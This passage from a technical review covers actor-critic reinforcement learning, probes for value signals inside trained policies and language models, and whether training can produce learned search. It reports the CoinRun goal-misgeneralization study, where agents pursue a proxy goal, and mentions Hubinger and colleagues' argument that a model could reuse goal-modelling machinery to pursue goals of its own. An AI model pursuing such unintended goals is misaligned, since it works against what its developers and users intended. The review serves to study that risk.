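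λ = 1 − 1/(αH).

With α = 0.5 and a 1,000-token answer, λ is 0.998, and the final reward has a weight of about 0.14 in the first token's advantage. The weight is nearly the same for longer answers.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of flat predictions in the critic's loss. When the only reward R comes at the end and λ = 1, every one of an answer's T positions has the same target. Writing v_t for the predictions and v̄ for their average, the loss splits into two parts:

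(1/T) Σ(v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(v_t − v̄)².

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. The true values still give the lowest average loss over enough answers, so this penalty can matter only because training data are limited. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions produce nearly identical updates, since their texts differ by one token.

The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three or four widely spaced positions in each answer. On seven sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with SP³O, 39.3% with GRPO and 37.6% with ordinary PPO. The gaps were much smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 50.5% with SP³O, 47.9% with GRPO and 48.5% with PPO. When three positions were chosen at random, the smaller model averaged only 36.6%, even though this also limits the penalty to three predictions.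 The spacing of the positions therefore seems to matter more than their number.

### Do critics earn their cost?

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that the answer depends mainly on the *batch size*, the number of attempts behind each update. They describe an estimated update by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true gradient, and is 1 if they match. The noise scale ν measures how much single attempts vary around that average. With a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is roughly

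c / √(1 + ν/B).

Suppose an imperfect critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 16 attempts, the cosine is 0.30 with the critic and 0.20 without it. With 1,024 attempts, it is 0.76 with the critic and 0.85 without it. The critic's advantage disappears at about 433 attempts, because larger batches average out noise but can't correct a systematic error.

The experiments broadly follow this pattern. The table gives the batch size at which GRPO matched or overtook PPO, for a policy that relies heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions (α = 0.1) and one that relies on them lightly (α = 1.5).

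| Task | Heavy reliance | Light reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| Running robot, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| Running robot, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
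| Running robot, 200 actions | Tied from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Language model, mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tied from 256 |
| Language model, computer tasks | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 |

Critics are most useful when attempts are scarce, and they remain useful at higher attempt counts when tasks are long or complex. In the computer tasks, where a model types commands over many turns, a version of PPO with intermediate reliance on the critic (α = 0.5) and 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. These figures are rough because each setting was run only once.

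One result suggests that the critic is useful almost entirely as a baseline. At every batch size in the pendulum and running tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of the lightly reliant version on a scale from 0 to 1, so judging the intermediate situations added almost nothing. In the language-model experiments, Wei and colleagues also trained the critics in advance and showed them the reference solution or the grading tests, which is help that an evaluator inside the policy wouldn't have.

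A trained critic may contain useful information that is lost when it serves only as a baseline. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes freezing a critic and using its predictions as the reward, with no program to check the answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics became more accurate than one trained by PPO with real rewards. A version that rounded the critic's scores to right or wrong was more stable but only matched PPO. In these experiments, the policy still chooses every token without using the critic.

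### Why the actor and critic need different information

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the agent only needs to detect whether the current part is defective, but the critic needs the number of parts left to predict the return, because each correct decision earns a reward. An agent given only the value of the situation couldn't tell good parts from bad ones. Its best policy would be to reject everything, since accepting a defective part ends the episode.

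When the actor and critic share a network body, they may need different features from it. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), features that suit the critic may be poor for choosing actions, and features that suit the actor may make the critic inaccurate enough to destabilise training. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) therefore gave each its own network and trained the policy network to predict advantages instead of values. They reported that separate networks learned from less experience and did better on new levels.

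Garcin and colleagues measured what separate networks learn on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. The table shows how much information each network's features carry, compared with those of a shared body.

| Information | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
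| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features identify individual levels, which helps it predict returns but encourages memorisation. The actor's features carry less information about levels and more about actions. Separate actor and critic networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the benefit of separating them.

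AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, gained about 600 Elo points when its policy and value estimates shared one network body. The amount and variety of data may explain the difference. AlphaGo Zero learned one game from millions of examples, whereas the Procgen agents trained on a limited set of levels that they could memorise. Garcin and colleagues found that training the actor's features to predict value does help when the batches are large and varied.

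The 37% increase in the actor's value information is surprising, since nothing trained the separate actor to predict returns. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. The policy had come to visit situations whose observations reveal more about value, and the actor extracted about the same share of that information as before. The critic affects the policy only through the advantages, so they must have led the policy to these situations. This bias generally made performance worse. A policy's features can therefore carry more information about value even when the policy is no better at evaluating situations.

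### When the actor ignores what the critic values

A policy can behave in ways that its own critic scores poorly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

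The critic had also failed to learn the importance of the coin. Across 950 images, its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable to test whether the actor and critic had learned the same substitute for the coin. The critic had learned to value being at the wall. Its score was typically highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there or come back. The actor had instead learned to move right, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

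Training never included the far side of the wall, so this doesn't show that the two networks conflicted in familiar levels. In those levels, moving right also leads to the wall, so the critic's advantages could train the actor even if the two networks learned different goals. More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents far more likely to collect it, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score also helps.

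The CoinRun actor may have had some evaluator of its own, but its behaviour at the wall shows that it wasn't acting on the critic's scores. PPO doesn't require it to, since the critic learns from its own loss and the policy never uses the critic's scores to choose actions. A successful actor-critic system therefore shows that evaluation can help train a policy, but not that training favoured an evaluator because acting on its scores brought better results, which is the claim the assembly argument disputes.

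## Value signals found inside trained policies

The CoinRun agent did not act on its critic's scores, but a policy network can also contain its own value estimates. If a network trained only to act learned to represent value and used that to choose its actions, training would have produced an evaluator that no designer asked for. Researchers have probed game-playing agents and language models for value signals, and they can usually detect something like value. Showing that the network uses this signal to choose actions is much harder.

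### Advantages in the output, but no V

Theory gives a reason to expect something like value in a good policy. Suppose an agent maximises its return plus a bonus of τ times the *entropy* of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy for this objective, known as the *soft-optimal* policy, gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ). Dividing by the sum of these terms makes the probabilities add up to 1, and taking logarithms gives

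log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ.

V(s) is τ times the logarithm of that sum. It is a *soft* value because it includes the entropy bonuses as well as the return. The right-hand side is the action's advantage divided by τ, so anyone who knows τ can calculate the advantages from the policy's output.

The three moves in the earlier tic-tac-toe position have action values of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 against a random opponent. With τ = 0.25, the soft-optimal policy plays them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time. Multiplying the logarithms of these probabilities by τ gives −0.10, −0.35 and −0.60, which are the action values minus a soft value of 0.85.

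The move probabilities at s don't determine V(s). If every move were worth 0.20 less, V(s) would fall by 0.20 and the probabilities would stay the same. An observer could still work out V(s) by following a whole game. Without discounting or chance, each step satisfies τ log π(a|s) = r + V(s′) − V(s). Adding up the steps cancels the intermediate values, so V(s) equals the total reward minus τ times the sum of the log probabilities. But a network can play perfectly without computing this sum.

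In the assembly-line example from the last section, a perfect actor needs features with only two states, one for accepting a part and one for rejecting it, and these don't determine V(s). Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse an actor does on new levels than on its training levels. The bound grows with the amount of information the actor's features carry about which level it is in. Values often differ between levels, so an actor that learns V(s) may be more likely to overfit.

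The identity is also weaker evidence about advantages than it looks. Any policy that gives every action some probability fits the equation if Q(s,a) is defined as τ log π(a|s) plus a constant. These numbers are real advantages only if the policy is close to soft-optimal for the actual reward, which is hard to achieve when τ is small. At τ = 0.01, the second-best tic-tac-toe move would have a probability of about one in 70 billion, so training would almost never try it and could not correct its score. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) cites the identity as a reason to look for value inside language models, not as proof.

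### Four tests for a value signal

A probe that predicts the return is only initial evidence that the policy uses an evaluator. The table lists four tests that a signal should pass before it counts as one.

| Test | What to check | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe on the activations predicts the return in new situations, and does better than a probe on the raw input | The probe works out the value by itself |
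| More than difficulty | The signal follows changes in the chance of success within a single problem | The probe only tells easy problems from hard ones |
| Used by the policy | Changing the signal changes behaviour as predicted, and control changes of the same size do not | The information is present but idle |
| Ranks actions | Raising the signal for one option makes the policy choose that option | The signal affects behaviour without guiding choice |

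The difficulty test matters most for language models. At the start of a mathematics problem, V(s) is the model's chance of solving it, so it measures how hard the problem is for that model. A probe can estimate this well and still be useless for choosing the next step, like the PPO critics that distinguished between problems but not between steps.

Testing whether a policy uses a value signal requires an intervention, as in the look-ahead experiments on Leela. Researchers can *steer* a network by adding a direction to its activations, or *ablate* part of it by setting activations to zero. But a failed attempt to steer is hard to interpret. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects a concept differed from the one that best changes it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. A policy might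 therefore use a value signal even if steering along the probe's direction has little effect.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) re-examined several claimed parallels between language models and brains. One apparent law about steering's causal effect depended on the intervention's units and arbitrarily chosen strength. Of three other parallels, only one held up in every model tested, and selection bias explained one of the failures.

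### The Sokoban network's value probe

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for value signals in the type of network whose path-building mechanism they later analyzed. It has 1.29 million parameters and three layers that run three times per move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. Its policy head and critic head share a body, so it was trained to estimate value as well as to choose moves.

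The probes predicted the output of that critic head. A linear probe on the whole board's activations explained 97.7–99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. This is expected because the critic head computes its output from the same body. Probes on the activations for only one square explained 41.0–79.2%. Averaging the activations over the board before probing raised this to 95.2–99.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the whole-board probes are indirectly counting the squares the agent has yet to step on. The agent loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it places and gains 10 for finishing, with γ = 0.97. With one box left, its return is about 7.5 if it needs 10 more steps and about 4.6 if it needs 20. Anything that encodes the planned route therefore also encodes most of the value.

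If they are right, the network settles on a route and the critic head then measures its length, so the value doesn't help choose the route. The researchers also checked by eye whether the single-square probes showed the values of competing plans, and found no such pattern. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't choose by generating several plans and comparing their predicted values. In later work they found pruning and competition between paths. This is a kind of evaluation, but it is spread over the board, so a probe for a single number might miss it.

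The same study shows that a probe can detect information accurately but reveal little about whether the agent uses it. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations to alter a probe's reading, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Actions changed as intended |
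|---|---|---|
| Direction each box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The network clearly uses the planned box movements. The other three readings have little effect, though two are fairly accurate. These tests covered plans, not value, so they don't show whether the policy uses the critic's information.

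### When the plans appear

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found similar plans in another Sokoban agent of this design. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent plan the long route. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. With random directions of similar size, it took the long route about 30% of the time and pushed a box along it 4% to 32% of the time.

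The agent's plans also improve when it has more time to compute before acting. When the researchers held it still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' readings of its plan became steadily more accurate. They also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more accurate plans solved more additional levels when given time to compute before acting, which suggests that planning and the ability to benefit from more computation develop together.

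Bush and colleagues believe the agent evaluates its plans. In their examples, it plans to push a box along the obvious route, then switches to a longer one when the obvious route turns out to be blocked. This suggests evaluation, but a network could also drop a blocked route using local rules about walls, without estimating either route's return. Their comparison over training tracks plans and thinking time but not the quality of the agent's value estimates, so it can't show whether a useful evaluator came first.

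### Value neurons in language models

Language models allow a cleaner test, since many of them never shared a body with a critic. Xu and colleagues looked for a small set of "value neurons", by which they mean individual coordinates of a model's hidden state at some layer. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers many questions, and a program marks each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
2. A small two-layer network, the value probe, learns to predict the result from the hidden state at each token. It learns by temporal differences, as TD-Gammon did.
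3. The researchers rank the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights on them and remove the lowest-ranked ones.
4. They test whether the reduced probe can still predict success from the question alone, before the model writes anything.

The measure of success is *AUC*, the chance that the probe scores a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC hardly fell when the probe kept less than 1% of the coordinates, or about 36 of 3,584 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. This held on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tests. A few coordinates are therefore enough for the probe, but the others may carry overlapping copies of the same information.

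The difficulty test is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor that uses only question length. The table gives the AUC of both on MATH500 (competition mathematics problems) and ARC (multiple-choice science questions).

| Model | MATH500, value neurons | MATH500, length | ARC, value neurons | ARC, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
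| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The value neurons usually do better than length, but length does better on both tests for the smallest model and almost as well on mathematics for Gemma. The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues report them at the best level of pruning. At the end of a finished answer, the AUC is mostly above 0.8. That is better evidence of a value signal, though detecting which problems are hard can still raise a probe's AUC.

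### Signals that follow single steps

Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. These are coordinates that track how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. The researchers estimated that chance as VinePPO does, by sampling several continuations from each paragraph break, then trained a probe to predict the change. This is the right kind of test for distinguishing value from difficulty, because the problem stays the same throughout.

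Xu and colleagues found only a weak signal. Among paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.28 across layers. With a cutoff of 0.1, it fell to 0.15. The probe would probably predict the effect of ordinary steps poorly, since they usually change the chance of success much less. They also measured each activation relative to its average over the whole answer, so the probe's reading at one paragraph depends partly on text the model had not yet written.

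Even a weak signal can help choose among possible next steps. In a further experiment, the model wrote four versions of its next paragraph and the dopamine probe picked one. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% with random selection and 67.3% when the model rated the versions itself. The probe therefore reads information that can be used to rank possible steps, at least after the model has written them. But an outside program did the ranking, as when a critic picks among a robot policy's proposals, so the result doesn't show that the model ranks steps this way when it writes alone.

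### What happens when the value neurons are removed

To test whether a model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Their model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, normally solves 75.2% of MATH500. They compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of other neurons, chosen at random, with a probe trained to predict the next token, or by Wanda, a standard method that ranks neurons by their weights and activity.

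| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but may not use them to represent value. Accuracy of 1.2% seems more likely to mean that the model can no longer write coherent mathematics than that it has lost an estimate of its progress. Some coordinates of a hidden state have unusually large activations, and zeroing one of these can disrupt every later layer, whatever the coordinate encodes. Zeroing random neurons is a weak control for this, because most single coordinates have little effect.

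Xu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with the coordinates that have large activations. In layer 2, they also tried four established methods for identifying unusually large or influential parts of the network. The most damaging of these reduced accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation in that layer, but the worst damage occurred in layers 3 and 5. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not give its results, and they still list both confounds as open.

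The evidence that the neurons are specific to reward comes from comparing tasks. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on a set of school mathematics problems and 16 on ARC. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. Answer length could also explain this difference, because recalling a fact takes only a few words and a mathematical solution can take hundreds. If the removal spoiled an average of one word in 500 at random, a 10-word answer would be unaffected 98% of the time, and a 500-word solution only 37%. A better control would be a task with long answers and little need for evaluation, such as copying out a long text.

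### Which models learned without a critic

The ablated model learned mathematics through GRPO, which has no critic. Xu and colleagues compared it with its base model, which had learned only to predict text, and with a model trained from the same base with PPO. They selected the top 1% of coordinates in each model and measured the overlap in layers 2 to 4. The base model shares roughly 44% of its selected coordinates with the GRPO model and 45% with the PPO model, compared with 1% expected by chance.

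A probe can therefore find these coordinates without a critic or reward training. This is consistent with the idea that predicting text already involves estimating whether a line of reasoning is going well, since a wrong turn changes what a writer is likely to put next. Another possible explanation is that the probe favours coordinates with large activations. Related models tend to have their largest activations in the same places, so the overlap would then appear whatever those coordinates encode.

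Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found a more specific signal. They gave Llama 3 70B a small game in its prompt. The model chose left or right, chose again, and only then received a reward that depended on both choices. It played 30 rounds, the first seven at random, and usually improved. Q-learning described its choices better than a rule that learned only from immediate rewards. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did no better than chance.

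The researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. One feature in block 34 of 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the Q-learning model they had fitted to Llama's choices. Its activation jumped when a reward or a transition was unexpected. Setting the feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner, whereas removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Holding the first feature at a large negative number also weakened the value signals in later blocks.

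This goes beyond decoding, since removing the feature changed behaviour in the expected direction. However, the highest correlation among many features and 80 blocks will look impressive partly because it was picked from so many. The least correlated feature may rarely be active, in which case removing it would do nothing. The autoencoders were also specific to each task, and Demircan and colleagues tested only one model.

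A model can also carry value signals for another agent. In a second experiment, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agents' temporal-difference errors, and removing them made the predictions worse. Llama had no goal in the grid, so the features helped it model the agents' learning. This kind of modeling should help with predicting text, because much of what people write describes someone pursuing a goal.

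The signals also track things other than reward. In a third task, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 linked points and predicted the next point. Demircan and colleagues found a feature that correlated at 0.60 with the errors in a temporal-difference forecast of which points would come up later. Removing this feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Llama may therefore have a general method for predicting several steps ahead, which produces values when it predicts reward.

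### Steering choices along a preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a signal that ranks options. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, such as a mathematics problem or a request for a story. They used these choices to score 6,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations after it had read a task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

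The probe might have learned only which kinds of task a model tends to choose. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but not what the model prefers. This probe predicted less well. They then told Gemma to play an evil character. Gemma's own probe went from scoring harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones to scoring them 1.15 points above, while the encoder's probe still scored them lower. The signal therefore follows changes in the model's preferences when the tasks stay the same, much as a value signal should follow changes in the chance of success within one problem.

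Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma's choices by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task in the pair and subtracting it from those for the other. The change was at most 6% of the activations' average length. Across the range of steering strengths, the probability that Gemma chose the favoured task went from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same direction worked when Gemma played six other characters, moving the probability from about 5% to 95% on average. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that choice alone can't explain an effect this large.

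This experiment passes the test of ranking actions more convincingly than the others. Luo and colleagues' grid-navigation models often failed to take the move that a probe rated best, whereas here changing the signal for one option reliably changes the choice. But the signal is a preference, and the scores behind it come from the model's choices, not from task outcomes. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the choices can reveal differences between options but not their overall level. This is expected from the soft-optimal identity, under which choices reveal advantages but not V(s).

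The preference vector could therefore be an early form of the decision itself rather than an estimate of anything. A network that builds up a tendency to pick one task would pass the same tests. To distinguish the two, researchers could use tasks with measurable success, change which option is likely to succeed, and check whether the signal changes before the model's choices do. For example, a model could repeatedly choose between two tools, one of which starts to fail halfway through. If the signal for that tool fell as soon as the failures appeared, and the model then switched, the signal would look like an evaluator, but if it fell only as the model's choices changed, it would look more like part of the decision.

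## Whether training rewards an evaluator before search exists

Researchers mostly probe finished networks, so their experiments rarely show the order in which a network's parts developed. According to the assembly argument, an evaluator brings no gain during training until the rest of a search can use it. A short calculation is enough to test that claim.

### The gain from a weak connection

Suppose a policy gives each action a score b(a), and the network also computes a number q(a) for each action, which may or may not be a good estimate of the action's value. A parameter k controls how much q(a) adds to the score:

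π(a) = e^(b(a) + k·q(a)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At k = 0, the estimates have no effect on play.

Let Q(a) be the true action values, so that the expected return is J = Σ π(a)Q(a). As k increases, each action's probability changes at the rate π(a)(q(a) − q̄), where q̄ is the policy's average estimate. Actions with above-average estimates become more likely and the others less likely. Multiplying these rates by the true values and adding them up gives

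dJ/dk = Σ π(a)(q(a) − q̄)Q(a) = Cov(q, Q).

The gain per unit of k is therefore the covariance between the estimates and the true values under the current policy. It is positive whenever actions with higher estimates tend to be better. The formula contains no world model or search.

For example, take two equally likely actions worth 0.8 and 0.4:

| Estimates for the two actions | Description | Gain per unit of k |
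|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | Accurate | 0.04 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | Far too low, but in the right order | 0.01 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | The state value, shared by both actions | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | Reversed | −0.04 |

With accurate estimates, raising k from 0 to 1 increases the better action's probability from 50% to 60% and the expected return from 0.60 to 0.64. Even the reversed estimates are useful, because training would make k negative, which corrects the reversal.

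The state value brings no gain, however accurate it is, because it is the same for every action in a given situation. This is also true in a longer task, where the total gain is the sum of the covariances from all the situations the policy visits. Each covariance is still zero, even if the state value differs greatly between situations. The assembly argument therefore holds for a state value that feeds every action equally, but not for an estimate that ranks actions even slightly better than chance.

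### Why the two parts can hold each other back

This calculation takes the estimates as given, but training also has to produce them. Changing one estimate changes the expected return at the rate

dJ/dq(a) = k·π(a)·A(a),

where A(a) is the action's advantage. At k = 0 this is zero for every action, so the results of play can't improve the estimates. If the estimates are also uncorrelated with the true values, k receives no gradient either, and neither part changes. This is the assembly argument in miniature.

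The deadlock is unstable, however. In the two-action example, let d be the difference between the two estimates. If training follows the exact gradient, k grows at the rate 0.1d and d at the rate 0.2k, so each speeds up the other. Starting from k = 0 and d = 0.01, the product kd reaches 1 after about 39 units of training time, and the policy then picks the better action 73% of the time. If d starts a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, this takes about 71 units, which is less than twice as long.

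Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so noise can hide a weak correlation. Suppose there are many actions whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each attempt succeeds or fails, with an average success rate of 60%. If the estimates have a correlation of ρ with the true values, the noise in the gradient for k becomes as small as the gradient after roughly 6/ρ² attempts. That is 600 attempts at a correlation of 0.1 and 60,000 at 0.01. In a varied task, a random estimate will usually have a very small correlation with the true values, so the deadlock could last a long time even though it isn't permanent.

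### What breaks the deadlock

Random initial weights are often enough, because a random estimate is almost never exactly uncorrelated with the true values. Designers of deep networks rely on a similar effect. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) describes layers that add α·F(x) to their input x, where F is the layer's usual computation and α is a learned parameter that starts at zero. At first, F does not affect the output and receives no gradient, but α receives one. Once α moves away from zero, F can learn too. This design makes it possible to train extremely deep networks, so starting a connection at zero is not a major obstacle in itself. However, an agent that learns from noisy game results may take much longer to start learning.

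A separate value loss trains the estimates even while k is zero. If the loss trains action values, as in Q-learning, k receives a useful gradient as soon as the estimates rank actions better than chance. An ordinary critic learns V(s), which the table shows is no use for this purpose, but it can still help indirectly if it shares a network body with the policy. In chess, detecting attacked pieces helps a network both predict the result and choose a move that saves them.

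The network may also have learned an evaluator for some other purpose. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system trained to predict humans will need to reason about people who pursue goals, and could then reuse that machinery to pursue goals of its own. The signals that Demircan and colleagues found when Llama predicted the moves of other agents are at least of a kind that could be reused this way. Reinforcement learning in such a network only has to strengthen a connection to an existing evaluator, which is much easier than building one.

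Two studies of language models support this idea. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which examines models playing the number game Countdown, concludes that a model's existing reasoning habits, especially checking its work and backtracking, help cause its later improvement under reinforcement learning. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that models that already backtrack can discover new strategies when trained with GRPO, while models that don't backtrack show limited or mixed gains. These habits appear in the models' written reasoning, so neither result identifies an internal evaluator. But checking a step is a form of evaluation, and the model can act on the result as soon as it has written it.

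### When one number for the whole situation is enough

A state value brings no gain when it adds the same amount to every action's score, but it can change behaviour if it feeds into the score of just one action. Suppose an agent can continue or stop. Stopping is always worth 0.5, while continuing is worth 0.8 in half of the situations and 0.2 in the other half. The agent currently chooses at random, so V(s) is 0.65 in the good situations and 0.35 in the bad ones.

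Adding k·V(s) to the score for continuing, and nothing to the score for stopping, changes the expected return per unit of k by 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.3 ≈ +0.049 in the good situations and 0.25 × 0.35 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.026 in the bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.011. Adding a constant instead of V(s) would gain nothing, so the benefit comes from telling good situations from bad ones. Training can therefore reward even a bare state value without a world model, if some action is worth taking only when things are going well, or only when they are going badly.

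The doubling cube in backgammon creates this kind of choice. A player who is offered a double must resign and lose one point or play on for two. If the player's chance of winning is p, playing on is worth 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 points, ignoring gammons and further doubles. This is better than −1 whenever p is above 25%, so the player only needs to know the value of the current position. Without the cube, resigning can't improve the result of a game, and training would reward it only if longer games were penalized.

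A state value can also help a player decide when to take risks. Suppose a wild sacrifice in chess wins about 20% of the time in almost any position. A player who otherwise has a 10% chance of winning should try it, and a player who otherwise has a 60% chance should not.

Reasoning models face similar choices. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) defines backtracking as spotting an error or dead end and explicitly revising the approach. If a fresh start would succeed 40% of the time and the current line of reasoning only 15%, the model should start over. It can decide this without predicting its next steps if it can estimate its current chance of success and knows roughly how often fresh starts succeed.

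An estimate of success can also guide how much effort to spend. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, and the model can recognise a correct answer, a second attempt raises its chance of success by p(1 − p). That is 25 percentage points when p is 0.5, but only 9 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. The estimate is more useful when training rewards short answers, because extra effort that lengthens an answer then lowers the reward. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) trains models this way and tracks how often their answers contain backtracking and checking. We can't tell from these counts whether an internal value estimate triggers the behaviours, since a model may also backtrack because it has noticed a specific mistake.

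### Could a whole search develop gradually?

An evaluator that helps by itself removes one obstacle to learned search, but it doesn't guarantee that the other parts will follow. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more attractive as the environment becomes more varied. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend, and building a search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, so the total for each kind is

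(P − f(x))/N + x.

With fixed habits, training's effort has to be divided among all N kinds, whereas a search can apply its full strength to whichever kind comes up. This is a good argument that search is often the best solution, but whether training can reach it depends on the shape of f. The table gives the totals for P = 1,000 and N = 50 under two invented cost functions. In the last column, any search requires an extra 400 bits, which represents parts that are useless until all of them are present.

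| Strength of the search, x | Cost x² | Cost 400 + x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| 24 | 32.5 | 24.5 |

A strong search beats no search in both columns. With the gradual cost, every small step towards strong search also raises the total. With the fixed cost, the total first drops from 20 to 13, so training that follows small improvements would stay at zero search. The assembly argument is therefore compatible with search being valuable in varied environments.

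Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training favours compact policies, and that a search is a compact way to encode a complicated one. In a long maze, for instance, a general path-finding procedure has a shorter description than a list of every turn. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* replies that short descriptions matter much more for human programmers than for gradient descent. A network's layers, arithmetic and memory are fixed, and a search uses capacity that better heuristics could have used. On this view, even a half-built search has to beat whatever else the network could learn with the same capacity. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes. Sokoban's varied levels seem to be a similar case, and networks did learn to plan there.

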